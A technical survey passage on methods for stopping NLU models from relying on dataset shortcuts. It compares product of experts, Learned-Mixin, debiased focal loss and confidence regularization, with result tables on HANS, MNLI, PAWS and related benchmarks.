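Clark and colleagues also added two simpler cues. In "Indicator", the first token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", it matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules one label out. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM. In the table, "shifted" is accuracy when the added tokens are random, and "same" is accuracy when they behave as in training. The gap between the two shows how much the model still relies on the cue. The last row is for a model trained with random tokens.

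| Training method | Indicator: shifted / same | Excluder: shifted / same | Dependent: shifted / same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Bias Product | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
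| Random tokens in training | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

On Indicator, where the independence assumption holds, the gate does not improve on the product. On Dependent, the gate adds 4 points on shifted data and cuts the gap from 13 points to 2. The entropy penalty mainly narrows the remaining gaps.

Reweighting, the simple baseline, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. It nearly fails on Excluder because the weights correct too little of the imbalance. The bias-only model gives the named label 3% and each of the others 48.5%, so the 97% of examples that follow the cue get a weight of about 0.52, and the 3% that contradict it get 0.97. After weighting, the contradicting examples make up only 5.5% of the data, but the cue would become useless only if they made up a third. On Indicator, the weights are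 0.2 and 0.9, which reduce the share of examples that follow the cue from 80% to 47%. The product avoids this problem on Excluder because the bias-only model already gives the named label a low probability, so the main model gains little by lowering it further.

### HANS

For the real word-overlap bias in MNLI, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features as the bias-only model. Two features indicate whether the hypothesis appears as a continuous span in the premise and whether all its words occur in the premise. The others measure the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and how close the two sentences' word vectors are. Clark and colleagues forced the classifier to give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it could only separate entailment from the other two labels.

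The table gives their results for BERT, averaged over eight runs. The last two columns are averages over the three kinds of HANS pair, calculated from their detailed scores.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Bias Product | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
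| Learned-Mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Reweighting, the simplest method, scored highest, but its lead over the bias product is too small to mean much because its eight runs ranged from 62.5% to 74.5%. Clark and colleagues suspect that the added complexity of the ensembles makes an already unstable result worse.

The breakdown matters more than the ranking because it shows that a good part of the product's effect was a change in which answer BERT preferred. The product raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by 45 points but lowered it by 34 on the entailed ones. It scored 53.7% on entailed pairs with lexical overlap, so BERT had begun to reject nearly half of those valid inferences. Learned-Mixin hardly changed accuracy on the entailed pairs, but it hardly helped on the non-entailed ones either. On the non-entailed subsequence pairs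 it scored 8.3%, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training. Only +H clearly improved accuracy on one group with almost no loss on the other, and the improvement was modest.

The recurrent model shows the change of preference more clearly. With +H, its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 1–4% to 27–61%, while its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from at least 97% to 47–67%. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.6% to 53.4%, barely above chance, and its accuracy on MNLI fell by 4 points. The older models tested by He and colleagues had also gained less than BERT.

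Xiong and colleagues repeated the BERT comparison with five runs per method, using Learned-Mixin with its entropy penalty. HANS accuracy was 61.2% with ordinary training, 68.1% with the product and 65.5% with Learned-Mixin, close to the 2019 figures. Learned-Mixin again kept its MNLI score (84.1%), while the product lost more than a point.

With a hypothesis-only bias model, the ranking of the two methods reversed. Learned-Mixin scored 80.0% on a hard subset of MNLI and the product 79.4%, compared with 76.8% for ordinary training. This time Learned-Mixin did worse on the ordinary test data, scoring 80.5% against 83.2% for the product. On the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, the product again did better, scoring 62.0% against 59.8% for Learned-Mixin and 56.5% for the baseline. So the gate does not inherently make the correction for bias milder, since the strength of the correction depends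 on the bias-only model and the weight of the penalty.

Later papers continued to use Learned-Mixin as a baseline. *DBR* (2025) reports its accuracy as 86.6% on QQP and 56.8% on PAWS. The PAWS score is well above that of Zhang and colleagues' BERT, but below the roughly 69% that a program would get on the Quora pairs in PAWS by always answering "not a duplicate".

### Enforcing independence

The gate works around a false assumption. In a follow-up paper, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer tried to make the assumption true instead. They trained a small model and a large one together, using the small one in place of the hand-built bias-only model, and put the label frequencies $p(y)$ back into the formula.

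Each model produces a short vector of features. The training procedure fits a separate small classifier on each vector to predict the label as well as that vector allows, then multiplies the two classifiers' predictions. If both vectors contain the same evidence, both classifiers use it in full and the product counts it twice. This makes the combined prediction overconfident and raises the loss, so training removes the evidence from one of the vectors.

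The independence constraint made little difference on text. Over ten runs, BERT scored 64.4% on HANS with the constraint and 64.3% without it, compared with 61.0% after ordinary training. On a hard subset of MNLI, the figures were 77.6%, 77.2% and 75.6%. The constraint helped far more in visual question answering, where removing it lowered the score by 9 points. Most of the gain on HANS thus came from having two models of different sizes, and dependence between the bias and the rest of the text may not be the main obstacle there.

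### Swear words and dialect

The assumption looks even weaker when the cue is also evidence for the label. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) applied Learned-Mixin to a large RoBERTa model that labels tweets as toxic or not. Many swear words in the data occur in toxic tweets, but people also swear in a friendly way. After ordinary training, RoBERTa wrongly flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words.

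With a bias-only model that counted those words, the rate fell to 43.7%. Accuracy on all tweets also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. False alarms on harmless mentions of minority groups, which this bias-only model did not cover, rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. When Zhou and colleagues kept the bias-only model at test time, the ensemble was competitive again. Discarding that model evidently lowered accuracy because a swear word does make a tweet more likely to be toxic.

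They also tried to reduce the tendency to flag African American English, using a bias-only model whose only input was each tweet's estimated dialect. The false alarm rate on harmless tweets in that dialect fell from 16.8% to 16.1%. Correcting suspicious labels lowered the rate more, to 12.7%. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite the tweets in white-aligned English, relabelled 954 "toxic" training tweets whose rewritten versions a classifier rated harmless, and trained on the new labels. A method that assumes the labels are correct can do little about bias that annotators have put into them.

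The plain product has done somewhat better on a related task. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy on whichever of 16 combinations of label and mentioned identity the model handled worst. The product raised BERT's accuracy on this measure from 59.0% to 66.0%. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups of examples gave 71.8%.

### Where the headline gains come from

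The abstract of the 2019 paper reports gains of 9 and 12 points, neither of them from text classification. The 9 points are from Adversarial SQuAD, in which a program must find the answer to a question in a passage that contains a misleading extra sentence. The bias-only model picked the sentence that shares the most distinctive words with the question. It ignored pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences never share these with the question. F1, here a measure of overlap with the correct answer, was 42.5 after ordinary training, 47.2 with the product, 42.3 with Learned-Mixin and 51.8 with +H. When the bias-only model did not ignore pronouns and numbers, +H scored 48.3. On the ordinary SQuAD data, +H lowered the score by nearly 5 points. On a second question-answering test, which asks about kinds of entity missing from the training questions, +H gained 5 to 7 points.

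The 12 points come from VQA-CP, a test in which a program answers questions about pictures and the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. The bias-only model was given only the question type. Accuracy was 39.2% after ordinary training, 39.9% with the product, 48.7% with Learned-Mixin and 52.1% with +H. This is the one real dataset on which the gate itself clearly helped. The gate tended to be higher where the cue was more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the gate and the bias-only model's expected accuracy. For a picture with 17 birds, where the bias-only model's top answer to "How many" was 2, the gate was 0.17. The entropy penalty raised it to 1.95, although the cue was just as misleading.

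*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) gives a reason to discount the VQA-CP figures. The answers that are common in VQA-CP's training data are rare in its test data and vice versa, so a model can score higher by favouring answers that the cue makes less likely, which is the error the gate was meant to prevent. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring whichever answers were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on number questions, where Learned-Mixin +H scored 72.6% and 31.1%. Most of the entropy penalty's gain came from the number questions, where Learned-Mixin scored 14.6% without it. On VQA v2, where the answers are more evenly balanced, the penalty lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 56.4%.

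## Weighting the loss and handling several biases at once

Clark and colleagues used reweighting only as a baseline, but it gave their best HANS score with BERT. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues developed reweighting into debiased focal loss, a method with adjustable strength, and compared it with a product of experts. They also trained the bias-only model alongside the main model instead of before it, and tried to remove two biases at once.

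### Debiased focal loss

Let $p_b(y)$ and $p_m(y)$ be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to the correct label $y$. The loss on one example is

$$L=-\big(1-p_b(y)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m(y).$$

The logarithm is ordinary cross-entropy, and the factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how fast the weight falls as the bias-only model becomes more confident in the correct label. A value of 0 gives ordinary training, and 1 gives plain reweighting. At the default of 2, an example with $p_b(y)=0.8$ gets a weight of 0.04 and one with $p_b(y)=0.1$ gets 0.81. The second example therefore counts about 20 times as much as the first, compared with 4.5 times under plain reweighting.

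The original focal loss, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 for detecting objects in images, computes each example's weight from the model's own confidence, so that training concentrates on examples that are still hard for the model. The debiased version uses the bias-only model's confidence instead.

A weight scales an example's whole gradient by one factor, whereas a product also changes how the gradient is divided among the labels. In the earlier example, the main model is untrained and the bias-only model gives 0.8 to contradiction and 0.1 to each other label. If the pair is an entailment, the ordinary gradient is −0.67 on the entailment score and 0.33 on each of the others. Focal loss shrinks these to −0.54 and 0.27. The product changes them to −0.90 for entailment, 0.80 for contradiction and 0.10 for neutral, so it lowers the contradiction score, which the cue favors, much more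 than the neutral score.

The two methods also converge to different probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough main model, weighting leads to probabilities proportional to $p(y\mid x)\,(1-p_b(y))^{\gamma}$, while the product leads to probabilities proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p_b(y)$. For the earlier perfect learner misled by "not", the correct probability of contradiction was 17%. Weighting gives 26% at $\gamma=1$, which under-corrects, and 7% at $\gamma=2$, which over-corrects. An exponent of about 1.4 would be right for this cue, but Clark and colleagues' "Excluder" cue would need about 4.4. A single exponent is correct for every cue only when there are two labels. That exponent is 1, because one minus the probability of one label is the probability of the other.

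Weighting the loss requires only one number per example, and the model that supplies it doesn't have to predict the task's labels. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) used a detector that predicts a demographic group from the main model's representation of a text. They gave less weight to training examples on which the detector was confidently right. In sentiment classification of tweets, this reduced BERT's gap in true positive rate between African American English and mainstream US English from 0.267 to 0.124, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.2%. In predicting occupations from biographies, the gap between women and men fell only from 0.136 to 0.122, and accuracy fell by 3 points.

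### Gains on HANS and the hard sets

For HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave the bias-only model features for the three forms of word overlap, the amount of overlap, and the similarity between BERT's representations of the two sentences. Over four runs, BERT's accuracy on HANS averaged 61.9% after ordinary training, 66.3% with the product and 69.3% with focal loss. Both methods kept its MNLI accuracy within 0.6 points of that after ordinary training.

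Focal loss raised average accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 25% to 49% and lowered it on the entailed pairs from 98% to 90%. The product raised the first to 37% and lowered the second to 96%. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, BERT scored 24% with focal loss and 15% with the product. Both methods changed BERT's preference between the answers much less than Clark and colleagues' product did, but they also left more of the bias uncorrected.

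With $\gamma$ raised to 3, the HANS score increased to 72.0%, but the MNLI score was 1.8 points lower than with ordinary training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on HANS itself, to match how Clark and colleagues had tuned Learned-Mixin +H. The untuned 69.3% is a fairer estimate, and is almost the same as the 69.2% that Clark and colleagues got with plain reweighting. The higher exponent may not have helped, although the two experiments also used different bias-only models.

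For SNLI, the bias-only model used the hypothesis alone. The table compares BERT with InferSent, an older model that encodes each sentence separately with a recurrent network before comparing them.

| Training method | BERT: SNLI test / hard (%) | InferSent: SNLI test / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5 / 80.5 | 84.2 / 68.9 |
| Product | 90.1 / 82.2 | 80.4 / 73.7 |
| Focal loss | 89.6 / 83.0 | 73.5 / 73.1 |

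With focal loss, BERT gained 2.5 points on the hard set and lost 1 point on the full test set, while InferSent gained 4.1 points and lost almost 11. The hard set makes up about a third of the test set, so InferSent's accuracy on the other two thirds must have fallen from about 92% to 74%. With the product, it fell only to about 84%, and InferSent's score on the hard set was slightly higher than with focal loss.

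Focal loss probably did more damage because it almost removes the examples that the bias-only model gets right. For an untrained main model, an example with $p_b(y)=0.8$ has a gradient of 0.20 on the correct label's score under the product but only 0.03 under focal loss. Some of those examples contain legitimate evidence, and InferSent has no pretraining on general text to make up for losing them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that raising $\gamma$ for InferSent reduced accuracy on the full test set but improved it on the hard set over a wide range of values.

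On the hard subset of the mismatched MNLI development data, BERT gained 1.4 points with focal loss and 1.7 with product of experts, and it lost nothing on the full set. With focal loss, InferSent again had a large drop on the full set, losing 9 points while gaining 2.5 on the hard subset.

### Training both models together

DRiFt and Learned-Mixin both use a bias-only model that has already finished training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead attach it to the main model and train both in one run, which they call end-to-end training. On each batch of examples:

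1. The bias-only model predicts the labels from the biased features, and its own cross-entropy loss updates its parameters.
2. The main model predicts the labels from the full input.
3. The bias-only probabilities enter the product or the weights, and the resulting loss updates the main model.

The two models may share parameters, such as those of a sentence encoder, but the bias-only loss must not update them. That loss falls when the encoder makes the label easier to predict from the hypothesis alone, so it would train the encoder to represent the cue that the method is meant to remove. The training code therefore blocks the bias-only gradient before it reaches the shared parameters.

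*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) had used the same block in visual question answering, where a question-only model shared the main model's question encoder. RUBi converts the question-only output into a number between 0 and 1 for each answer and multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.5% to 47.1%, but its formula made no difference when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues applied it to HANS.

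End-to-end training is more convenient, but the main model trains more or less normally until the bias-only model has learned the cue. An untrained bias-only model gives each of three labels a probability of about one third, so at $\gamma=2$ every example starts with a weight of about 0.44.

Whether the bias-only model is trained separately from the main model or jointly with it doesn't seem to matter much. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tried both with focal loss, using a very small BERT as the bias-only model and five seeds. On non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, the main model scored 75.3% with separate training and 74.0% with joint training. On subsequence pairs, it scored 57.6% with joint training and 45.9% with separate training, but the standard deviations were 10 and 7 points.

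In a later variant, from *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), the bias model is a small classification layer on the main model's intermediate representations, and each model's predictions change the weights of the other's training examples.

### Two biases at once

MNLI contains both hypothesis cues and word overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train a separate bias-only model for each, because a single classifier with all the biased features could learn relations between them. The product extends easily to several bias-only models:

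$$p_c(k)\propto p_m(k)\prod_j p_{b_j}(k).$$

For focal loss, they average the bias-only models' scores for each label, apply softmax, and use the result as $p_b$ in the weight.

Suppose the hypothesis-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and each other label 0.1, while the overlap model is uniform. The uniform model has no effect on the product, but in the average it lowers the combined probability to 0.59. This raises the weight at $\gamma=2$ from 0.04 to 0.17, so the correction is weaker. If the overlap model instead gives the same probabilities as the hypothesis-only model, the average stays at 0.8, but the product gives a combined probability of 0.97, which is too high if both models are responding to the same cue.

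The table gives the results for BERT on the mismatched MNLI data, its hard subset and HANS.

| Bias-only models | Method | MNLI (%) | Hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis | Product | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Hypothesis | Focal loss | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Overlap | Product | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Overlap | Focal loss | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
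| Both | Product | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Both | Focal loss | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Using both bias-only models together improved scores on both tests and kept most of the gain that each produced alone. Correcting only for hypothesis cues lowered the HANS score by 1.2 to 1.5 points. This drop could be due to chance, since the standard deviation after ordinary training was 1.9 points.

A real drop could occur because a model denied one shortcut may rely more on another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an image classifier trained on pictures with informative backgrounds did worse on shifted tests than one trained on pictures with both such backgrounds and watermarks. They infer that removing a weak shortcut, here the watermark, could increase reliance on a stronger one.

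The HANS result also conflicts with that of He and colleagues, whose hypothesis-only bias model greatly improved BERT's results on non-entailed HANS pairs. They used a full BERT as the bias-only model and trained the main model for eight passes through the data, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a shallow classifier and three passes. Either difference could explain the conflict.

Joint debiasing worked less well with a third bias. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* added a bias-only model that uses only sentence lengths. BERT scored 63.8% on HANS after ordinary training. It scored 61.5% with a product of all three bias-only models and 54.6% with reweighting that multiplied the three weights for each example. Correcting for overlap alone had given 71.0% with the product and 69.2% with reweighting.

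The length model may be the cause, since correcting for length alone also lowered the HANS score, to between 57% and 60%. Multiplying weights can also discard a lot of data. If three bias-only models each give the correct label a probability of 0.5, the example's weight falls to 0.125, although none of the models is confident.

Training three main models, one for each bias, and combining their predictions gave 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, compared with 83.5% on MNLI for ordinary training. This requires running all three models at test time, and some of the gain may come simply from combining several models.

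Ravuru and Srivastava took the opposite approach in 2026 and gave a single bias-only model all the cues that their tests had confirmed, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They also tried adding to the product example weights based on how often each cue occurs with each label. The weights raised RoBERTa's HANS score only from 78.0% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, they lowered its worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 61.8%.

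### Transfer to other datasets

HANS and the hard sets target the same biases as the bias-only models. For a broader test, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and evaluated it on twelve other test sets. These included science questions, pronoun resolution and QQP, where they treated duplicate questions as entailment and all other pairs as neutral.

Both methods improved accuracy on ten of the twelve datasets, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. The average gain on these ten was 1.2 points with focal loss and 1.1 with the product. The largest gain was on SciTail, the science dataset, where the product raised accuracy from 67.6% to 71.4%. Neither method improved accuracy on the two MNLI sets, and three of the four results there were 0.5 to 0.8 points lower. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected this, because MNLI has much the same biases as SNLI and a model that avoids them loses a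 useful cue.

The gains are hard to interpret because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the strength of debiasing separately for each target dataset. They chose $\gamma$, or for the product an exponent on the bias-only probabilities, from seven values using labelled development data from the target. For MNLI, they tuned on one of the two sets and tested on the other. Ordinary training had no equivalent setting to tune, and trying seven versions and keeping the best can by itself produce a gain of a few tenths of a point. Most developers who want a model to work on unfamiliar data also have no labelled examples of it.

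Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, tested transfer without tuning on the target datasets, though in question answering. They trained BERT on Natural Questions, a dataset of search questions with answers in Wikipedia passages, and used four bias-only models. For 65% of the questions, at least one bias-only model found the right answer, so reducing the weight of every biased example would affect most of the training data. Focal loss with averaged bias weights raised the share of exactly correct answers on six unseen datasets from 34.0% to only 34.4%.

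Their own weighting method uses the smallest of an example's four bias weights, so an example loses weight only if all four bias-only models answer it correctly, which was true of 23% of the questions. It also reduces the influence of biases that are very common in the dataset. This method scored 35.7% on the unseen datasets, but its main model also learned from the probabilities of a separately trained "teacher" model. Without the teacher, the score fell by 1.95 points, which is more than the whole gain.

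## Lowering confidence instead of discarding examples

A product of experts and a weighted loss both make the main model learn less from examples that the bias-only model gets right, but most of these examples are correctly labeled and contain real evidence as well as the cue. In experiments by Utama and colleagues, training BERT in a product of experts with an overlap-based bias-only model lowered its accuracy on the matched MNLI test set by 1.6 points.

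Most of the drop in MNLI accuracy came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. When Utama and colleagues put the bias-only model back into the product at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but the poor results on HANS returned too.

The loss may occur because the main model learned too little from the biased examples, which a better training method could fix. Or some of BERT's ordinary accuracy may come from the cue itself, in which case a model that ignores the cue will lose that accuracy. Putting the bias-only model back can't show which explanation is right, because it answers the biased examples correctly in either case.

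### Softened targets

Confidence regularization, the method that Utama and colleagues propose, keeps every example in training but teaches the main model to be less sure of the biased ones. It uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another model's probabilities instead of from the labels:

1. Train the bias-only model, and record the probability $\beta$ that it gives to the correct label of each training example.
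2. Train a "teacher", a BERT identical to the main model, in the ordinary way on the full training set. Record its probabilities $\hat p_k$ for each example.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power $1-\beta$ and renormalise them:

$$s_k=\frac{\hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j \hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}.$$

4. Train the main model with the loss $-\sum_k s_k\log p_m(k)$, which is cross-entropy with the softened probabilities as targets.

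If $\beta$ is 0, the targets are the teacher's original probabilities, and if it is 1, every label gets the same target. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to the correct label and 0.08 and 0.02 to the other two. At $\beta=0.8$, the targets are about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. At $\beta=0.1$, for an example that contradicts the cue, they are about 0.87, 0.10 and 0.03. The method has no strength setting to tune, which is useful because many shifted test sets have no development data.

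In the example with $\beta=0.8$, lowering confidence gives an untrained main model a gradient of 0.15 on the correct label's score, compared with 0.20 under the product and 0.67 in ordinary training. The size of these first updates doesn't support Utama and colleagues' argument that the main model now has enough incentive to learn from every example. The methods differ more in the model that training eventually produces.

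Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so the teacher's most probable label also has the highest target. In the earlier example of a perfect learner misled by "not", the product corrected the probability of entailment to 67%. If that learner were the teacher, the main model would give 47% to contradiction and 33% to entailment, and would still choose the wrong answer.

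The method can work in practice because a real teacher has already seen the training examples and fits most of them, including many that contradict the cue. Its targets for those stay confident and correct, while the targets for examples that follow the cue become soft. For example, if "not" indicates contradiction 80% of the time and the teacher always gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, a model that saw only the "not" would learn a probability of about 40% for contradiction, instead of the 80% it would learn from the labels. That is still more than the 33% for a useless cue, but not much more. But the correct label affects the targets only through $\beta$, so if the teacher misclassifies a training example, the main model learns the mistake.

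### MNLI and HANS

Over five runs, confidence regularization raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on the matched MNLI development data at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Its HANS results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points compared with 1.2 for confidence regularization. Nearly all the gain from confidence regularization came from subsequence pairs, where accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5%, and constituent pairs, where it rose from 57.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on lexical overlap pairs rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

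The advantage was less clear for hypothesis cues. With a hypothesis-only bias model, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the hard subset of matched MNLI from 76.8% to 78.3%, half the gain of the product, which reached 79.8%. On the full development data, confidence regularization lost no accuracy, scoring 84.6%, while the product lost about a point, scoring 83.5%, and Learned-Mixin scored 80.5%.

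Utama and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. Distillation without softening, which uses no information about the bias, scored 64.4% on HANS and 84.6% on MNLI. Training on ordinary labels, with each example weighted by its softened target for the correct label, scored 65.3% and 84.7%. So about 3 of the 8 points gained on HANS could come from distillation alone. This makes the comparison with the product slightly uneven, because the product's main model had no teacher. Compared with the distilled BERT, which is a fairer baseline, softening gained 4.7 points on HANS and lost 0.3 on MNLI.

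### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. On matched MNLI, the error was 9.0 for ordinary BERT, 7.7 for the product, 9.9 for Learned-Mixin and 5.4 for confidence regularization. Results were similar on mismatched MNLI, with 8.5 for BERT and 5.6 for confidence regularization. On non-entailed subsequence pairs from HANS, the regularized model was less confident than BERT, and its more confident answers were more often right.

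Better calibration on MNLI is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports that language models that appear well calibrated are often more prone to shortcut learning. A model can rely on a cue that is right 80% of the time and still be well calibrated, as long as the data stay the same.

Another, simpler way to lower calibration error is to rescale a trained model's scores. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, divided the scores by a single number, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on held-out data. This doesn't change any of the model's answers, so it still makes the same errors on HANS. Averaged over their datasets, the calibration error of ordinarily trained models fell to 1.6% on familiar data but was still 11.3% on shifted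 data.

### Duplicate questions

The trade-off is clearest on the Quora data. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP with a bias-only model based on word overlap, then tested BERT on the high-overlap Quora pairs in PAWS. The table shows accuracy separately for each correct label.

| Training method | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
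| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

The product gained 40 points on non-duplicates in PAWS and lost 26 on duplicates. It also lost almost 8 points on duplicates in QQP itself, so the damage extended beyond artificial sentences. Confidence regularization lost much less, but it gained only 10 points on the non-duplicates and still misclassified four out of five of them as duplicates. Utama and colleagues describe this as a balance point, but it is at least as accurate to say that the method left most of the bias in place.

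None of the methods trained BERT to distinguish duplicates from non-duplicates well. By calculation from the table, BERT's "duplicate" labels were correct 33% of the time after ordinary training, 34% with confidence regularization and 39% with the product. Choosing pairs at random would give 31%, the share of duplicates in the whole set. The product made BERT a little better at telling the pairs apart, but much of the change in its scores came from labelling fewer pairs as duplicates.

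The cause is that overlap features alone predict the right answer for almost 80% of QQP training examples. The bias-only model is right with a confidence above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. The product and the weighted loss therefore suppress more than half of QQP, and the main model has to learn the task from the rest.

Softening runs into the same shortage in another way. If the teacher gives 0.95 to the correct label and $\beta$ is 0.8, the target is only 0.64 against 0.36, so most of QQP gives a weak training signal. The model can also still learn the cue. Suppose 80% of high-overlap pairs are duplicates. By the same arithmetic as for "not", a model that saw only the overlap would learn a probability of 53% for "duplicate". This slight preference is enough to decide any pair whose meaning the model can't work out, and for BERT that seems to include most of PAWS.

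Utama and colleagues measured the effect of more counterexamples by adding up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and testing on 10,000 others. With all 2,500 added, ordinary BERT scored 71.6% overall and confidence regularization scored 77.1%. The product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates, but its accuracy on duplicates fell much further. Confidence regularization thus works best when the training data already contain a fair number of examples that contradict the cue. With more of them, ordinary training may be enough, as it was for Zhang and colleagues.

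### Can a model avoid the cost?

Alavi points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) that ignoring the cue unavoidably loses some accuracy if the cue carries information that the rest of the text lacks. Suppose that a two-label classifier can classify 90% of examples correctly from their meaning, and that for the other 10% only the cue helps and is right 80% of the time. Using the cue on that 10% gives an overall accuracy of 98%, and guessing gives 95%. No training method can close this 3-point gap without using the cue. If the cue were always wrong in the test data, using it would give 90%, and guessing would still give 95%.

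Cues are also hard to separate from legitimate evidence inside a trained model. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase the directions in BERT's representations that encode a set of verified MNLI cues. This lowered the model's MNLI score by about 15 points and did not make the model more robust.

A developer who can run two models can also combine them. Kumar and colleagues trained one model normally and another with a method meant to make it robust, calibrated each on familiar data, and averaged their probabilities. Across eleven natural shifts, none of them in text, the combined model averaged 90.3% accuracy on familiar data and 74.5% on shifted data, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the ordinary models and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust ones.

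According to their analysis, averaging works when the cue is merely absent or weaker in the new data, because the ordinary model becomes less confident and the robust model determines the prediction. If the cue points the wrong way, the ordinary model is confidently wrong and makes the average worse. They tested the misleading case on a version of MNLI in which negation predicts contradiction in training, but not in the groups that count at test time. On familiar data the combined model scored 82.8%, close to the ordinary model's 82.9% and above the robust model's 81.5%. On the worst group it scored between the ordinary model's 65.5% and the robust model's 77.4%. The cue also points the wrong way in non-entailed HANS pairs and PAWS non-duplicates, which is why restoring the bias-only model brought back the old failures.

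*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) fades the correction by raising the bias-only probabilities to a power that falls steadily during training. This makes the probabilities more even, so the main model learns more from the biased examples late in training. The bias-only model was itself a BERT, trained on a small sample and not aimed at any particular cue. With a product of experts, fading raised F1 on QQP duplicates from 77.4 to 80.7, recovering about a third of the loss relative to ordinary training, which scored 87.9. It lowered F1 on PAWS non-duplicates from 69.4 to 59.8, giving up about a fifth of the gain over ordinary training, which scored 17.6.

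The best recent results for BERT come from a method that mixes examples. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small BERT and treat the examples it gets wrong as likely counterexamples to shortcuts. When the main model trains on any other example, the method blends that example's internal representation with that of a random counterexample with the same label, which makes up between 0 and 50% of the blend. This dilutes the cue, while the label stays valid and the example keeps its full weight in the loss. Their table gives averages over five runs and includes new runs of the older methods. The last column shows training time on MNLI.

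| Training method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 90.2 | 33.8 | 4 |
| Product | 83.8 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 51.3 | 6 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 71.9 | 89.8 | 52.7 | 7 |
| InterpoLL (mixing) | 84.6 | 75.6 | 89.8 | 56.9 | 5 |

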